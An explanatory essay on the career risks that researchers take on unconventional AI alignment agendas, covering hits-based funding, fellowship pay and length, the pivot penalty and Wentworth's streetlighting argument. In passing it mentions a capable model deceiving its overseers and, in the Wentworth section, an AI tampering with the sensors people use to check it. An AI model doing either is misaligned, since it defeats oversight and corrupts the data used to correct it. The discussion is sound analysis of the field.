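# Career risk and failure tolerance for researchers pursuing unconventional approaches to AI alignment

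## How a portfolio that expects failures affects the people it funds

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check everything they do. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute says that AI should act as people intend, that it should not cause unintended damage, and that people should be able to supervise and correct it. It adds that methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones. Much of the research is therefore speculative, and a good deal of it will probably fail.

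Some funders openly expect many of their grants to achieve little and hope that a few large successes will make up for the rest. The researchers they fund are in a different position, because each has one career and time for only a few attempts.

### Framings and agendas

Researchers disagree about what the alignment problem is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) splits any definition of alignment into what has to be aligned and what it has to be aligned with, and finds three broad answers in the literature. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does the tasks its developers or users set. Others ask whether a system creates or worsens undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. A third group worries about future systems that pursue goals of their own and escape human control.

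These answers can lead people to judge the same work in opposite ways. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make things up is progress to someone worried about misinformation, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent, which could help it deceive its overseers.

An alignment framing is a view of what the problem is and how it divides into subproblems. A research agenda is a programme of work, usually lasting years, that follows from a framing. A framing is unconventional if few researchers and funders hold it, regardless of its merit.

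For a sense of the numbers, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by the group Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment: adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output. Most of the industry funds that work. The survey also lists agendas that probably occupy ten people or fewer, among them:

- **Brain-like AGI safety:** find the circuits in the human brain that produce social and moral instincts, and work out how they operate.
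- **Natural abstractions:** develop a theory of how minds and machines learn concepts, and of when one system's concepts translate into another's.
- **The learning-theoretic agenda:** build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, human and artificial, that defines what it means for two of them to be aligned.

The survey is based on about two hours of work per entry and, by its own account, mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about. It probably missed some small agendas.

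Researchers with a rare framing of alignment may be judged by reviewers who don't share it and who consider a correct result irrelevant or even harmful. Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences recruit separate pools of reviewers for different conceptions of alignment, and they point to evidence that two of the main communities largely cite their own members. This would help the larger camps most, because a framing with ten adherents may not have enough qualified reviewers to form a pool once collaborators recuse themselves.

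Funders nevertheless have a reason to want such work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues for supporting research that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale as expected, and for having people outside the large AI companies do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". Research is uncorrelated in this sense if it would not fail for the same reasons as other research.

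### The case for hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means funding whatever has the highest expected value, while accepting that many grants will achieve little and a few will account for most of the good. Expected value is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The best-known proponent of hits-based giving is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a funder financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It published an article on the approach in 2016 and restates the argument in *Hits-Based Giving*.

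In Coefficient Giving's example, one of two $1 million grants would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Coefficient Giving would see the two as equally promising because both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation.

Coefficient Giving offers several reasons for thinking that a funder who accepts a high risk of failure will do better than a cautious one. Philanthropists do not answer to voters or shareholders, so they can back ideas that governments and companies cannot. Ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal have usually found money already, so the neglected ones are usually strange and uncertain. Coefficient Giving also cites past successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research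 that led to the contraceptive pill. These cases show that very large successes happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often a funder can expect one, because Coefficient Giving collected them while looking for patterns behind highly successful giving.

Coefficient Giving suspects that its own estimates err towards optimism more often than pessimism, and it says that "failed high-risk bets can have real costs". For both reasons, it will sometimes prefer a safer grant even when its estimates favour a riskier one. It also acknowledges that its funding for gene drives, a genetic technology for combating malaria, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and that many of its science grants have ended without materially advancing their fields. It regards such disappointments as part of pursuing large successes.

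It does not discuss how failures affect the people who did the work. Its example of the worst plausible case for a grant is an advocacy campaign that sets back a policy goal, which harms a cause rather than a grantee.

### The same bets from two sides

The following numbers illustrate why the omission matters, but they are not estimates of real success rates. Suppose each research bet takes two years and has an independent 10% chance of success. A funder with 30 such grants can expect about three successes. The chance that all 30 fail is about 4% (0.9³⁰), so the funder has a 96% chance of at least one success. A researcher who makes three of these bets in a row has a 73% chance (0.9³) of having no success after six years.

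If ten researchers make three bets each, the funder has a 96% chance of at least one hit, but on average about seven of the ten researchers will have none. A single researcher would need 60 years to have the same chance of a hit.

The gap narrows as the odds improve, but it stays wide across the range that a funder of speculative work might have in mind:

| Chance that each bet succeeds | Funder with 30 grants has at least one success | Researcher has no success after three bets |
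|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 86% |
| 10% | 96% | 73% |
| 20% | more than 99% | 51% |
| 30% | more than 99% | 34% |

Many real outcomes fall between success and nothing. Coefficient Giving expects many of its grants to perform about as well as predicted without being hits, and a researcher whose agenda fails may still publish useful results or learn skills that an employer wants. The calculation also leaves out two things that make matters worse for the researcher.

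A researcher's bets are not really independent. Coefficient Giving looks for people with strong track records because it finds that past performance predicts future results. It also tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and outputs that an outsider can recognise and assess quickly. This is a sensible way to choose grants, but it means that a researcher whose first bet fails has to seek support for the second with a weaker record, whereas a funder with 30 grants still has 29 running after one fails.

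Time also limits how many bets a researcher can make. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving says that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. If so, someone starting now may complete only one or two bets that matter. If each has a 10% chance of success, the chance of having no success is 90% with one bet and 81% with two.

Independence between agendas also matters to the funder. Suppose all 30 agendas rest on one shared assumption with an even chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the funder's chance of at least one success falls to 50%, from 96% if the agendas were independent. A researcher's chance of having no success after three agendas rises only from 73% to 76%. The funder therefore gains a great deal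 when researchers spread out over different framings, while an individual researcher gains almost nothing from holding an unusual view and faces a smaller job market and fewer reviewers.

A portfolio that expects failures creates career risk for the researchers it funds, which is the chance that a failed agenda leaves them worse off in income, employability or standing than safer work would have. A funder can reduce this risk through failure tolerance, a commitment not to cut researchers' pay, funding or standing because early results are poor.

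### Where the comparison with venture capital breaks down

Coefficient Giving compares its approach to venture capital, in which investors buy shares in many young companies and make most of their money from a few of them. It suggests the approach may suit philanthropy even better, because a philanthropist can pursue long-term goals without needing a financial return. This seems to describe the funder's position correctly, but the researcher is more like the founder of one of the companies, who also cannot spread the risk.

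*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) compares the cash that venture-backed founders in the United States received over two decades with what they would have earned in a risk-free salaried job. Founders took a below-market salary and a share of the company's value when it was sold or went public. That share brought in $5.8 million on average, but almost three-quarters of founders received nothing from it, and a few received more than a billion dollars.

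Hall and Woodward then asked what guaranteed sum a founder should accept in place of this gamble. They assumed a moderate dislike of risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two). Someone this averse to risk would be equally happy with a guaranteed 80% of their current income or a coin toss that either halves or doubles it. To such a person, the founder's gamble was worth only slightly more than zero at the company's launch.

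So even with equity, the bargain is poor for a cautious founder, and the researcher usually has no equity. A researcher whose agenda succeeds can expect a better reputation, job offers and easier funding, which are valuable but far smaller than the rare, enormous payoffs that raise the average for founders. The researcher also has no share in the funder's other projects.

While the grant lasts, a researcher may well be better off than a founder. A grant can pay a full salary from the first day, whereas founders accept less than the market rate, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries where that helps them compete for talent. Most of the career risk comes after the grant ends. A researcher who cares about alignment also has, in a sense, a stake in every other bet, since everyone benefits if someone else's agenda works. This probably explains why people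 take such risks at all, though a colleague's success will not help them find their next job.

Founders also tend to get financial relief earlier. In *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship*, Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) show that founders' cash pay rises substantially once the company has developed its first product. How long that is expected to take is therefore critical to whether people with good alternatives want to found a company. By the same reasoning, a research agenda that will produce few visible results for several years is likely to deter researchers who could earn well elsewhere.

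Philanthropy also differs from venture capital in that a successful grant does not return money to the funder, even if it does enormous good. Any financial support for researchers whose projects failed therefore has to compete with new grants for the same budget. Coefficient Giving does invest in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it gives the equity to a malaria charity to keep its policy funding free of any financial interest, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled by a small grantmaking platform. The nearest thing to equity for a researcher is probably a prize for completed work. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, had paid out $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September 2026.

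Leniency is also harder for a funder than for an investor in one respect. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* points out that a grant can make the world worse, for instance by paying for a dangerous experiment, whereas shares in a limited company cannot be worth less than nothing to their owner, however much harm the company does. A funder who promises to tolerate failure still needs to be able to stop work that is doing damage.

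### Who funds the work, and on what scale

Funders of alignment research vary widely in size and in how easily outsiders can approach them. The largest foundation, Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and in September 2026 expected to pass $1 billion for the year. According to Manifund, it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications. Small regranting funds, which let individual grantmakers decide on their own, are more open to independent researchers, who work on grants without an employer or university post. Manifund itself had given about $7 million to some 167 projects in 2026 by the start of November. Such funds can be fragile. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over grants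 to individuals, and a smaller successor took its place. Government programmes include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications and has £27 million from public, philanthropic and corporate backers. AI companies run their own research teams and also fund outside work, and OpenAI supplied about £5.6 million of that £27 million. Individual donors may soon matter much more. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the AI company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 share offering. Many of its employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and it is not known how much of this money will go to alignment research.

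The later sections are for researchers deciding whether they can take the risk of an unconventional agenda, funders who want to encourage such risks without paying people to be idle, and reviewers who must judge projects that have failed.

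## Working out what a failed research bet costs the researcher

A researcher whose agenda fails has usually already lost money by working for less than a job would have paid. Once the grant ends, they may also go months without income and struggle to explain to a new employer why they spent the last few years on it. The lost money is fairly easy to count, but the damage to their career is harder to measure. Studies of scientists who change fields offer some guidance on that damage.

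### Pay while the grant lasts

Before it closed in 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund often paid people 70% of what they could have earned in industry to try alignment research for about six months, and it could continue the support if the work went well. The discount was mainly meant to deter people who only wanted the money, and fund managers varied it. An engineer who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70%, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full amount or more.

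In the United States, a grant is usually worth less than a salary of the same size. A self-employed researcher has to pay the employer's share of payroll taxes, buy health insurance and save for retirement without an employer's contribution, and usually cannot claim unemployment benefit when the grant ends. Some countries, such as Sweden and Brazil, exempt certain research grants from income tax, so a researcher there may keep more of a grant than of an equal salary.

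How much a researcher gives up also depends on the alternative. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes a graduate student who told the biologist Carl Bergstrom that academic careers had become so hard to get that it made sense to gamble aggressively. Someone in that position gives up little by choosing an unconventional agenda, because the safer path was also risky, while an experienced software engineer gives up much more.

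### How long support lasts

A researcher's funding horizon is how long they can count on support before having to renew it. For most people entering alignment research, it is now a few months.

Five fellowships that recruited in 2026 show the range. MATS is a nonprofit that pairs fellows with established researchers in Berkeley and London. The AI company Anthropic runs a programme in which fellows work on the company's research priorities, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April. The Pivotal Research Fellowship is a similar programme in London (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026). The AIAF Fellowship, which the AI Alignment Foundation runs with the company AE Studio, had only six places and focuses on neglected approaches.

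| Fellowship | Initial length | Pay | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, for most fellows |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Possible, length not stated |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 21 weeks | Monthly stipend, amount not in the announcement | None announced |
| Pivotal Research Fellowship | 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus weekday meals | Up to 6 months |
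| AIAF Fellowship | 8 weeks | $12,000 | None announced |

None of the five programmes guarantees even six months of support at the outset, so extensions matter a great deal. They are common where programmes offer them. MATS accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for one, according to its *Autumn 2026* page, and Häberli and colleagues report about 90% for Pivotal's last cohort. A MATS fellow who gets the full extension has a little over 14 months of support, but learns this only after the fellowship has begun.

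The programmes differ more in pay than in length. Anthropic's stipend works out at about $200,000 a year, the AIAF Fellowship's at $78,000, and MATS's initial stipend at $60,000 before counting housing and meals. MATS has since improved its terms, and its winter 2027 programme will pay $6,400 a month for 12 weeks. The AIAF Fellowship is the shortest of the five and the only one built around neglected approaches. But AE Studio's alignment team sets the research direction, so the fellowship may not suit someone with their own framing.

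Someone with their own research agenda is more likely to need an individual grant. The Transformative AI Fund, which succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund, is open to individuals and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. EA Funds, which runs it, promises funding that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure" in the launch announcement but gives no standard grant length. The fund began with about $1 million and is trying to raise more. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in the 16 months to April 2023.

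Coefficient Giving has a programme of grants for people changing careers. When it was called Open Philanthropy, most of these grants lasted less than a year, with PhD funding the main exception, and recipients could not expect a renewal. Staff sometimes told independent researchers that a second grant was unlikely. The current terms, in *Career development and transition funding*, look much the same. Its examples of possible recipients include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to move into interpretability, an engineer who wants three months to study information security, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. The professor is taking by far the smallest risk of the three, since a sabbatical normally ends with a return to a salaried post.

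### The gap after a grant and the work of filling it

A researcher can fail to get a grant renewed even when the research has gone well. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it partly because they preferred to do other work. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. A grantee who relied on either fund now has to persuade funders who don't know them.

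The next position can take months to start. In 2026, the time between the application deadline and the first day was about three weeks for the AIAF Fellowship, eight for Pivotal, 16 for MATS and 19 for OpenAI. OpenAI set 25 July as its deadline for notifying people who had applied by 3 May. Someone who starts applying only when the money runs out should plan for a gap of around four months, or longer if the first applications fail.

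Many former grantees who apply to research programmes will fail to get a place. Häberli and colleagues say that Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26% chance of at least one offer. A former grantee probably has better odds than the average applicant, but the ten decisions are not fully independent, because the same weak point in a CV may put off every selector.

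MATS estimates that its first application form takes one to two hours, and Pivotal estimates less than an hour plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Applicants who do well then face interviews and work tests, so the strongest candidates spend the most time. Individual grants used to be quicker and easier to get than places in these programs. In the period that Bergal and colleagues cover, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond. Its successor has made fast replies a priority but has not yet committed to a response time.

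### Work that outsiders cannot read

A gap is easier to close if the researcher has something to show for the grant. Suppose someone spends two years on a mathematical theory of agents and concludes that it cannot work. They may be left with notes, partial proofs and a few forum posts that perhaps 20 people can evaluate. An employer outside that group cannot easily tell whether the researcher did excellent work on a hard problem or achieved very little.

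The Anthropic fellowship illustrates the selection criteria a researcher faces after a failed bet. It doesn't require a PhD or earlier papers, which helps. But it does require fluent Python, and it lists experience with language models, deep learning frameworks and open-source projects as something strong candidates may have. A researcher who had spent two years on theory would have gained little of this.

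Coefficient Giving describes how one past grant recipient, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft and used her grant to take a master's degree in machine learning. She later co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark for attacks that get language models to ignore their safety training, and now works at the UK AI Security Institute. People can make sense of a degree or a benchmark without knowing how the researcher frames the alignment problem. Her case illustrates how recognisable work can help a career, but Coefficient Giving chose to publicise it, so it doesn't show how often such grants turn out well.

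### Skills that may not transfer

Researchers who leave a failed agenda often have to change fields, and the best evidence on how much this sets them back comes from outside AI. In 2025 Dashun Wang of Northwestern University and several colleagues published a study in *Nature* of 26 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. As Musser reports, they found what they called a pivot penalty, in which papers attract fewer citations when their authors move away from their home discipline. Just over 7% of papers by veterans of a discipline were among the most-cited 5%, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers.

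The penalty was larger the further researchers moved from their earlier work, and it has grown over the decades. Researchers who switched to COVID-19 during the pandemic also faced it, even though their work was in high demand.

Wang's team attributes the penalty mostly to the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar field. The penalty is about as large for young scientists as for established ones, who should suffer more if the cause were lost reputation because they have more of it to lose. Newcomers also tend to cite unusual combinations of sources and engage less with what the field already knows. This suggests that they either miss important work or present good ideas in a form that specialists find hard to use.

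In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee praises the data but thinks the study explores the benefits of pivoting too little. The referee also suggests other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

A researcher whose agenda has failed may still do better to move, despite the penalty. The study compares papers by people who moved with papers by people who stayed, and most of those who stayed presumably still had something worth pursuing. Someone whose agenda has failed is choosing between moving and continuing work they no longer believe in. The study also measures citations, which are at best loosely related to pay and employment, and people who change fields may differ from those who do not in ways that affect their citations. Its findings don't apply to an engineer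 who goes back to writing software, because that engineer is not trying to publish in a new field.

The study suggests that a researcher's first work after a large move will probably get less attention than they are used to, and that a small move is safer than a large one. A researcher who came to alignment from another discipline may face the penalty twice, once on entering the unconventional agenda and again on leaving it.

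The penalty appears to be milder early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. It measured the distance between each applicant's previous degree and the programme applied for, and controlled for grades, test scores, the rank of the applicant's undergraduate university and other factors. The average change of field reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about as much as a drop of 0.06 in grade average would.

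Those who got in took longer to finish. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7% lower. They had about as many publications and citations as other students and were no more likely to produce exceptional work, so there was no sign that changing fields was a gamble with a large upside.

Having a referee who published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. This result was statistically significant on both of Xiang and colleagues' alternative measures of distance, but not on their main one. Applicants with such referees may also have been better prepared to begin with. Still, a researcher on an unconventional agenda could, with little effort, arrange a small project each year with someone in a larger field, who could later vouch for them.

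### Strain

The evidence on strain comes mostly from individual accounts. Independent researchers describe the stress of raising new funding every year without knowing whether they could keep doing so for ten years. They also often work without colleagues or a manager, so there may be nobody to tell them that a bad month is normal. Long-Term Future Fund managers weighing one applicant's options thought a master's degree would be less of a personal strain than independent research, because universities offer more social and mental health support.

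A failed agenda probably makes all of this worse, because the researcher has to look for work when they have the most reason to doubt their own judgement.

### Where former fellows end up

Where fellowship programmes report what their former fellows do now, most are still in the field. MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Anthropic says that more than 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time. *Astra Fellowship*, a forum post by bruce, reports that 80% of the first cohort of a fellowship at Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, found full-time jobs in AI safety.

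The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives more detailed figures for people who stayed on after the main programme. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD and 6% worked at technical safety organisations, while 17% had not yet found employment. The cohort had only 36 members, so each percentage represents a small number of people. The independent researchers were employed in a sense, but many would have needed new funding before long.

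None of these figures separates people whose agendas failed from those whose agendas succeeded. They come from the programmes themselves, and some rest on voluntary surveys. An earlier MATS survey, for example, found 78% of respondents in alignment work, but only 46% of alumni replied. Most fellows also work on topics their mentors supply, and a failed project on a popular topic probably does less damage than one on a topic few people have heard of. The figures are evidence that a good fellowship is usually a reasonable way into the field, but they don't cover what happens to a researcher whose unconventional agenda collapses after three years.

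### A worked example

A software engineer who earns $200,000 a year might take a 12-month grant that pays 70% of that. If the research agenda fails and it takes four months to find another job at the old salary, the engineer loses $60,000 during the grant and about $66,700 in the gap, or about $126,700 altogether. On the same terms, the loss would be about 63% of a year's pay at any salary.

The gap in employment costs the researcher more than the year of lower pay. The researcher loses 30% of a month's salary for each month on the grant and all of it for each month out of work, so four months out of work cost as much as about 13 months on the grant.

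The table compares this with several ways of doing two years of research. It assumes that pay stays constant, and it ignores taxes.

| Funding | Lost during grants | Lost in gaps | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year grant, then a four-month gap | $60,000 | $66,700 | $126,700 |
| Two one-year grants, with a four-month gap after each | $120,000 | $133,300 | $253,300 |
| Two-year grant, then a four-month gap | $120,000 | $66,700 | $186,700 |
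| Two-year grant, with the next job found before it ends | $120,000 | None | $120,000 |

A two-year grant costs the engineer more in total than a one-year grant if the same gap follows each. But it costs $66,700 less than two one-year grants with a gap between them. If the engineer uses the last few months of the two-year grant to find a job, it costs slightly less than a one-year grant followed by unemployment.

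The engineer could also look for work during a one-year grant, which would cut the loss to $60,000. But if the search takes four months of full-time effort, it uses a third of the research time, compared with a sixth of a two-year grant. A longer grant also helps if the agenda fails early, because the researcher can try something else while still being paid.

Other losses could easily be larger than these differences. If the employer's benefits and share of payroll tax were worth 15% of salary, losing them for 16 months would cost another $40,000. Returning to a job that paid 5% less than the old one for five years would cost the engineer $50,000.

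Suppose the one-year bet has a 10% chance of success, and that success leads directly to a job at the old salary. Based on the figures above, the expected loss is about $120,000, so success would have to bring the engineer an extra $1.2 million over a career for the bet to break even financially. A few people in AI may earn that much more because of a research breakthrough, but most would have to justify the bet by the good the research might do.

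### What to settle before accepting a grant

Some experienced people advise against leaving a job for a single year of funding. They suggest negotiating for two or three years, or finding a second funder who will cover another year or two if the first withdraws. They give little weight to informal assurances of a later grant or an exit grant, even from well-meaning funders. Their original concern was with Open Philanthropy, whose priorities had shifted in ways they thought grantees would find hard to predict.

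Staff who ran Open Philanthropy's transition programme thought shorter grants were reasonable as long as recipients knew the terms. The grants were explicitly for a transition, and the staff guessed that most recipients found paid work in less than a year. The critics agreed that much of the funding could be short-term, but they worried about people giving up good careers in the hope of funding that might not come.

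How long a grant should last depends mostly on whether the researcher can find a job afterwards. Six months is often enough for a physicist who wants to learn interpretability, since AI companies and institutes hire for that work. A researcher with a framing that only ten people share has few possible employers, and may need a year just to learn enough to begin. A second year matters much more for that researcher, and a one-year grant is hard to justify unless they could easily return to their old career.

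A funder may make a first grant to someone with only a 20% chance of turning out to be excellent, because it is a cheap way to find out. Most people funded on that basis should expect their grants not to be renewed. Some grantees overlook this and reason that if they could get money this year, they can get it again next year, when they will have more experience and better connections.

The date of the renewal decision deserves as much attention as the length of the grant. To avoid a four-month gap, a researcher needs to know the answer at least four months before the money ends. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* page says that Coefficient Giving makes most decisions under its capacity-building programme within three months. If a renewal decision takes three months, a researcher on a 12-month grant would have to apply after five months of work, when an ambitious agenda may have produced few results.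 On a 24-month grant, they could wait until month 17.

Coefficient Giving asks recipients of transition grants to report any other income during the grant period, and it may change the amount or length of the grant in response. A researcher who lines up a second funder as a backup should therefore ask in advance whether the first will reduce its support. Researchers can reach several funders at once through Lightcone Commons, a new platform with funding rounds expected about every three months. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it passed nearly all of its pending applications to the platform, but only where applicants had agreed to let other funders see them. Giving that permission takes little effort and could save months.

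The cost of a failed bet also depends on whether the researcher can use the grant for another topic. Bryce Cai, another recipient whom Coefficient Giving describes, planned to spend a transition grant on introductory AI safety projects. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered him an internship, he dropped the plan with the funder's support, and the internship led to a permanent job. A researcher whose grant is tied to one agenda has a reason to keep quiet if they discover four months in that the agenda is hopeless.

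Researchers can control some of the risk themselves. They can work on the agenda in their spare time and resign only once a grant is signed, or ask their employer for unpaid leave. They can also save money, which is much easier before taking a 30% pay cut than after. An engineer who spends $6,000 a month, including health insurance, needs $24,000 to get through a four-month gap and $36,000 for six months.

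## Telling when the need for visible results is changing the research

Savings can cover a gap in funding, but it is better to avoid the gap by having something to show when the renewal application is due. Funders and employers look for legible output, meaning results that outsiders can recognise and assess quickly, such as papers, benchmarks and code. The need to produce legible output can change which questions researchers work on, sometimes without their noticing.

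### How a near renewal changes the question

The researcher in the earlier example has a 12-month grant and must apply for renewal after five months. The reviewer does not share the researcher's framing and has many other applications to read. The reviewer can see at once whether there is a paper, but cannot easily tell whether five months of notes on a hard problem are a promising start or a dead end. The researcher knows this from the first day, and so has a reason to choose a question that will probably have an answer by month five over one that will not, even if the slower question matters more.

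Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year project has an 80% chance of producing a paper. A three-year project has nothing to show until the end, when it has a 30% chance of producing an answer worth ten papers. Over three years, short projects would produce 2.4 papers on average, and the long project would produce the equivalent of three. A funder who can commit for three years should therefore prefer the long project, but a researcher who faces renewal every year should probably avoid it, because the money is likely to stop before the project ends.

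The same shift can happen across a whole field even if nobody changes their plans. Suppose 50 researchers work on quick questions and 50 on slow ones, and funders renew 80% of the grants for quick questions and 40% for slow ones. After three rounds of renewals, about 26 researchers working on quick questions and three working on slow ones still have funding. A newcomer would see almost nine in ten people in the field working on quick questions, and might reasonably conclude that those are the important ones.

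### What funders and fellowships ask to see

Coefficient Giving asks for "clear goals and legible outputs" and turns down a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. Some conceptual work can't easily meet that standard. A researcher asking whether "goal" is the right concept for describing a neural network may not know what a good answer looks like until a year into the work.

In other ways the policy suits unusual research. Coefficient Giving does not require conventional evidence or a consensus among its staff, and it lets experienced staff approve some grants on their own. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's protein design lab, which wanted to use machine learning methods that were then unproven, and Baker later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But Baker was already a leader in the field, and newcomers don't have the kind of strong record that can reassure a funder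 while results are still years away.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants then worked with Institute staff on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would help, before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the final 60.

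The early stage was much harder to pass. About 700 applicants missed the shortlist and only 41 were turned down after it, so most rejected applicants never got help explaining their idea or an in-depth expert review. The innovation criterion should favour an unusual framing, but feasibility and actionability are easier to show for an experiment than for a question that may turn out to be confused. Still, the Institute funded some work from unexpected directions. One project applies the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems, though the economists leading it hold chairs at Yale and MIT.

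A rejected applicant may also have to wait a long time to apply again. The UK AI Security Institute had planned a new round for summer 2026, but according to its page for *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for visible results more directly in their fellowships. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial research output by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, and is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work. At Anthropic, mentors pitch empirical projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them over four months, aiming for a public output. Over 65% of the more than 200 people who have taken part since early 2025 have published work from the Anthropic fellowship.

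That rate suggests that the Anthropic programme is good at what it sets out to do. It is weak evidence about whether deadlines distort research, because the mentors propose questions that suit a four-month project. A researcher who arrived with an unconventional agenda would probably have to set it aside until the fellowship ended.

An insight into alignment may help others build more capable AI, so a newcomer may have to choose between publishing it as proof of ability and keeping it private for safety.

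### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, gave the best-known account of this pressure in December 2024. *The Field of AI Alignment* claims that most alignment researchers now work on easy problems rather than the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The post assumes that streetlighting is happening, refers doubters to earlier writing, and tries to explain how it came about.

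Its main explanation is selection. Two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets some modest but tangible results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he is making progress on something, though they can hardly measure whether his work helps.

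Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide problems and ruin the data for training it to behave. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterward by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, calling the easier version useful progress, or hoping that near-term AI will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, people like Carol don't think about it at all, because their friends treat the work as useful.

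Wentworth acknowledges that the selection argument would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, since Alice would still leave and Bob would still stay. A reader can therefore accept that this selection happens without accepting Wentworth's verdict on the field.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see a way into the hard problems, and giving them a community of their own. That might reduce flinching from those problems. But a physicist on a six-month grant would face the same renewal decision as Alice, so better recruits would help only if they made visible progress quickly or found more patient funders.

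### The replies

Several critics objected to the example of Alice and Bob. Nobody has shown that eliciting latent knowledge is hopeless, or that debate cannot help with alignment. Alice may have given up at the first serious obstacle. Bob may be learning things he could not have learned by thinking alone. If Alice is good at governance, her move may also be a sensible use of her time.

A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* objects more broadly that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems. It also repeats a point by Leo Gao, another participant in the discussion, that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted that this was normal, but complained that in alignment the most popular work was poor and would stop being relevant once someone solved the rest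 of the problem.

The history of language models offers evidence for both sides. For years, some specialists dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the true problem of language, and they were wrong to think the work led nowhere. Anyone who is sure which problems are the real ones therefore has reason for doubt. But academics also paid little attention at first to GPT-2 or to early research on how models improve with scale, which suggests that popularity was a bad guide too.

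Critics also pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard parts are, so most theorists must be at least partly wrong. A researcher with secure funding and no need to show results could spend years on an irrelevant problem. One critic guessed that this kind of stubbornness had done about as much damage as streetlighting, citing agendas that were prominent in 2018 and had since made little progress. This seems the most important reply for a funder, because protecting researchers from the need for results removes one thing that might make them stop working on the wrong problem.

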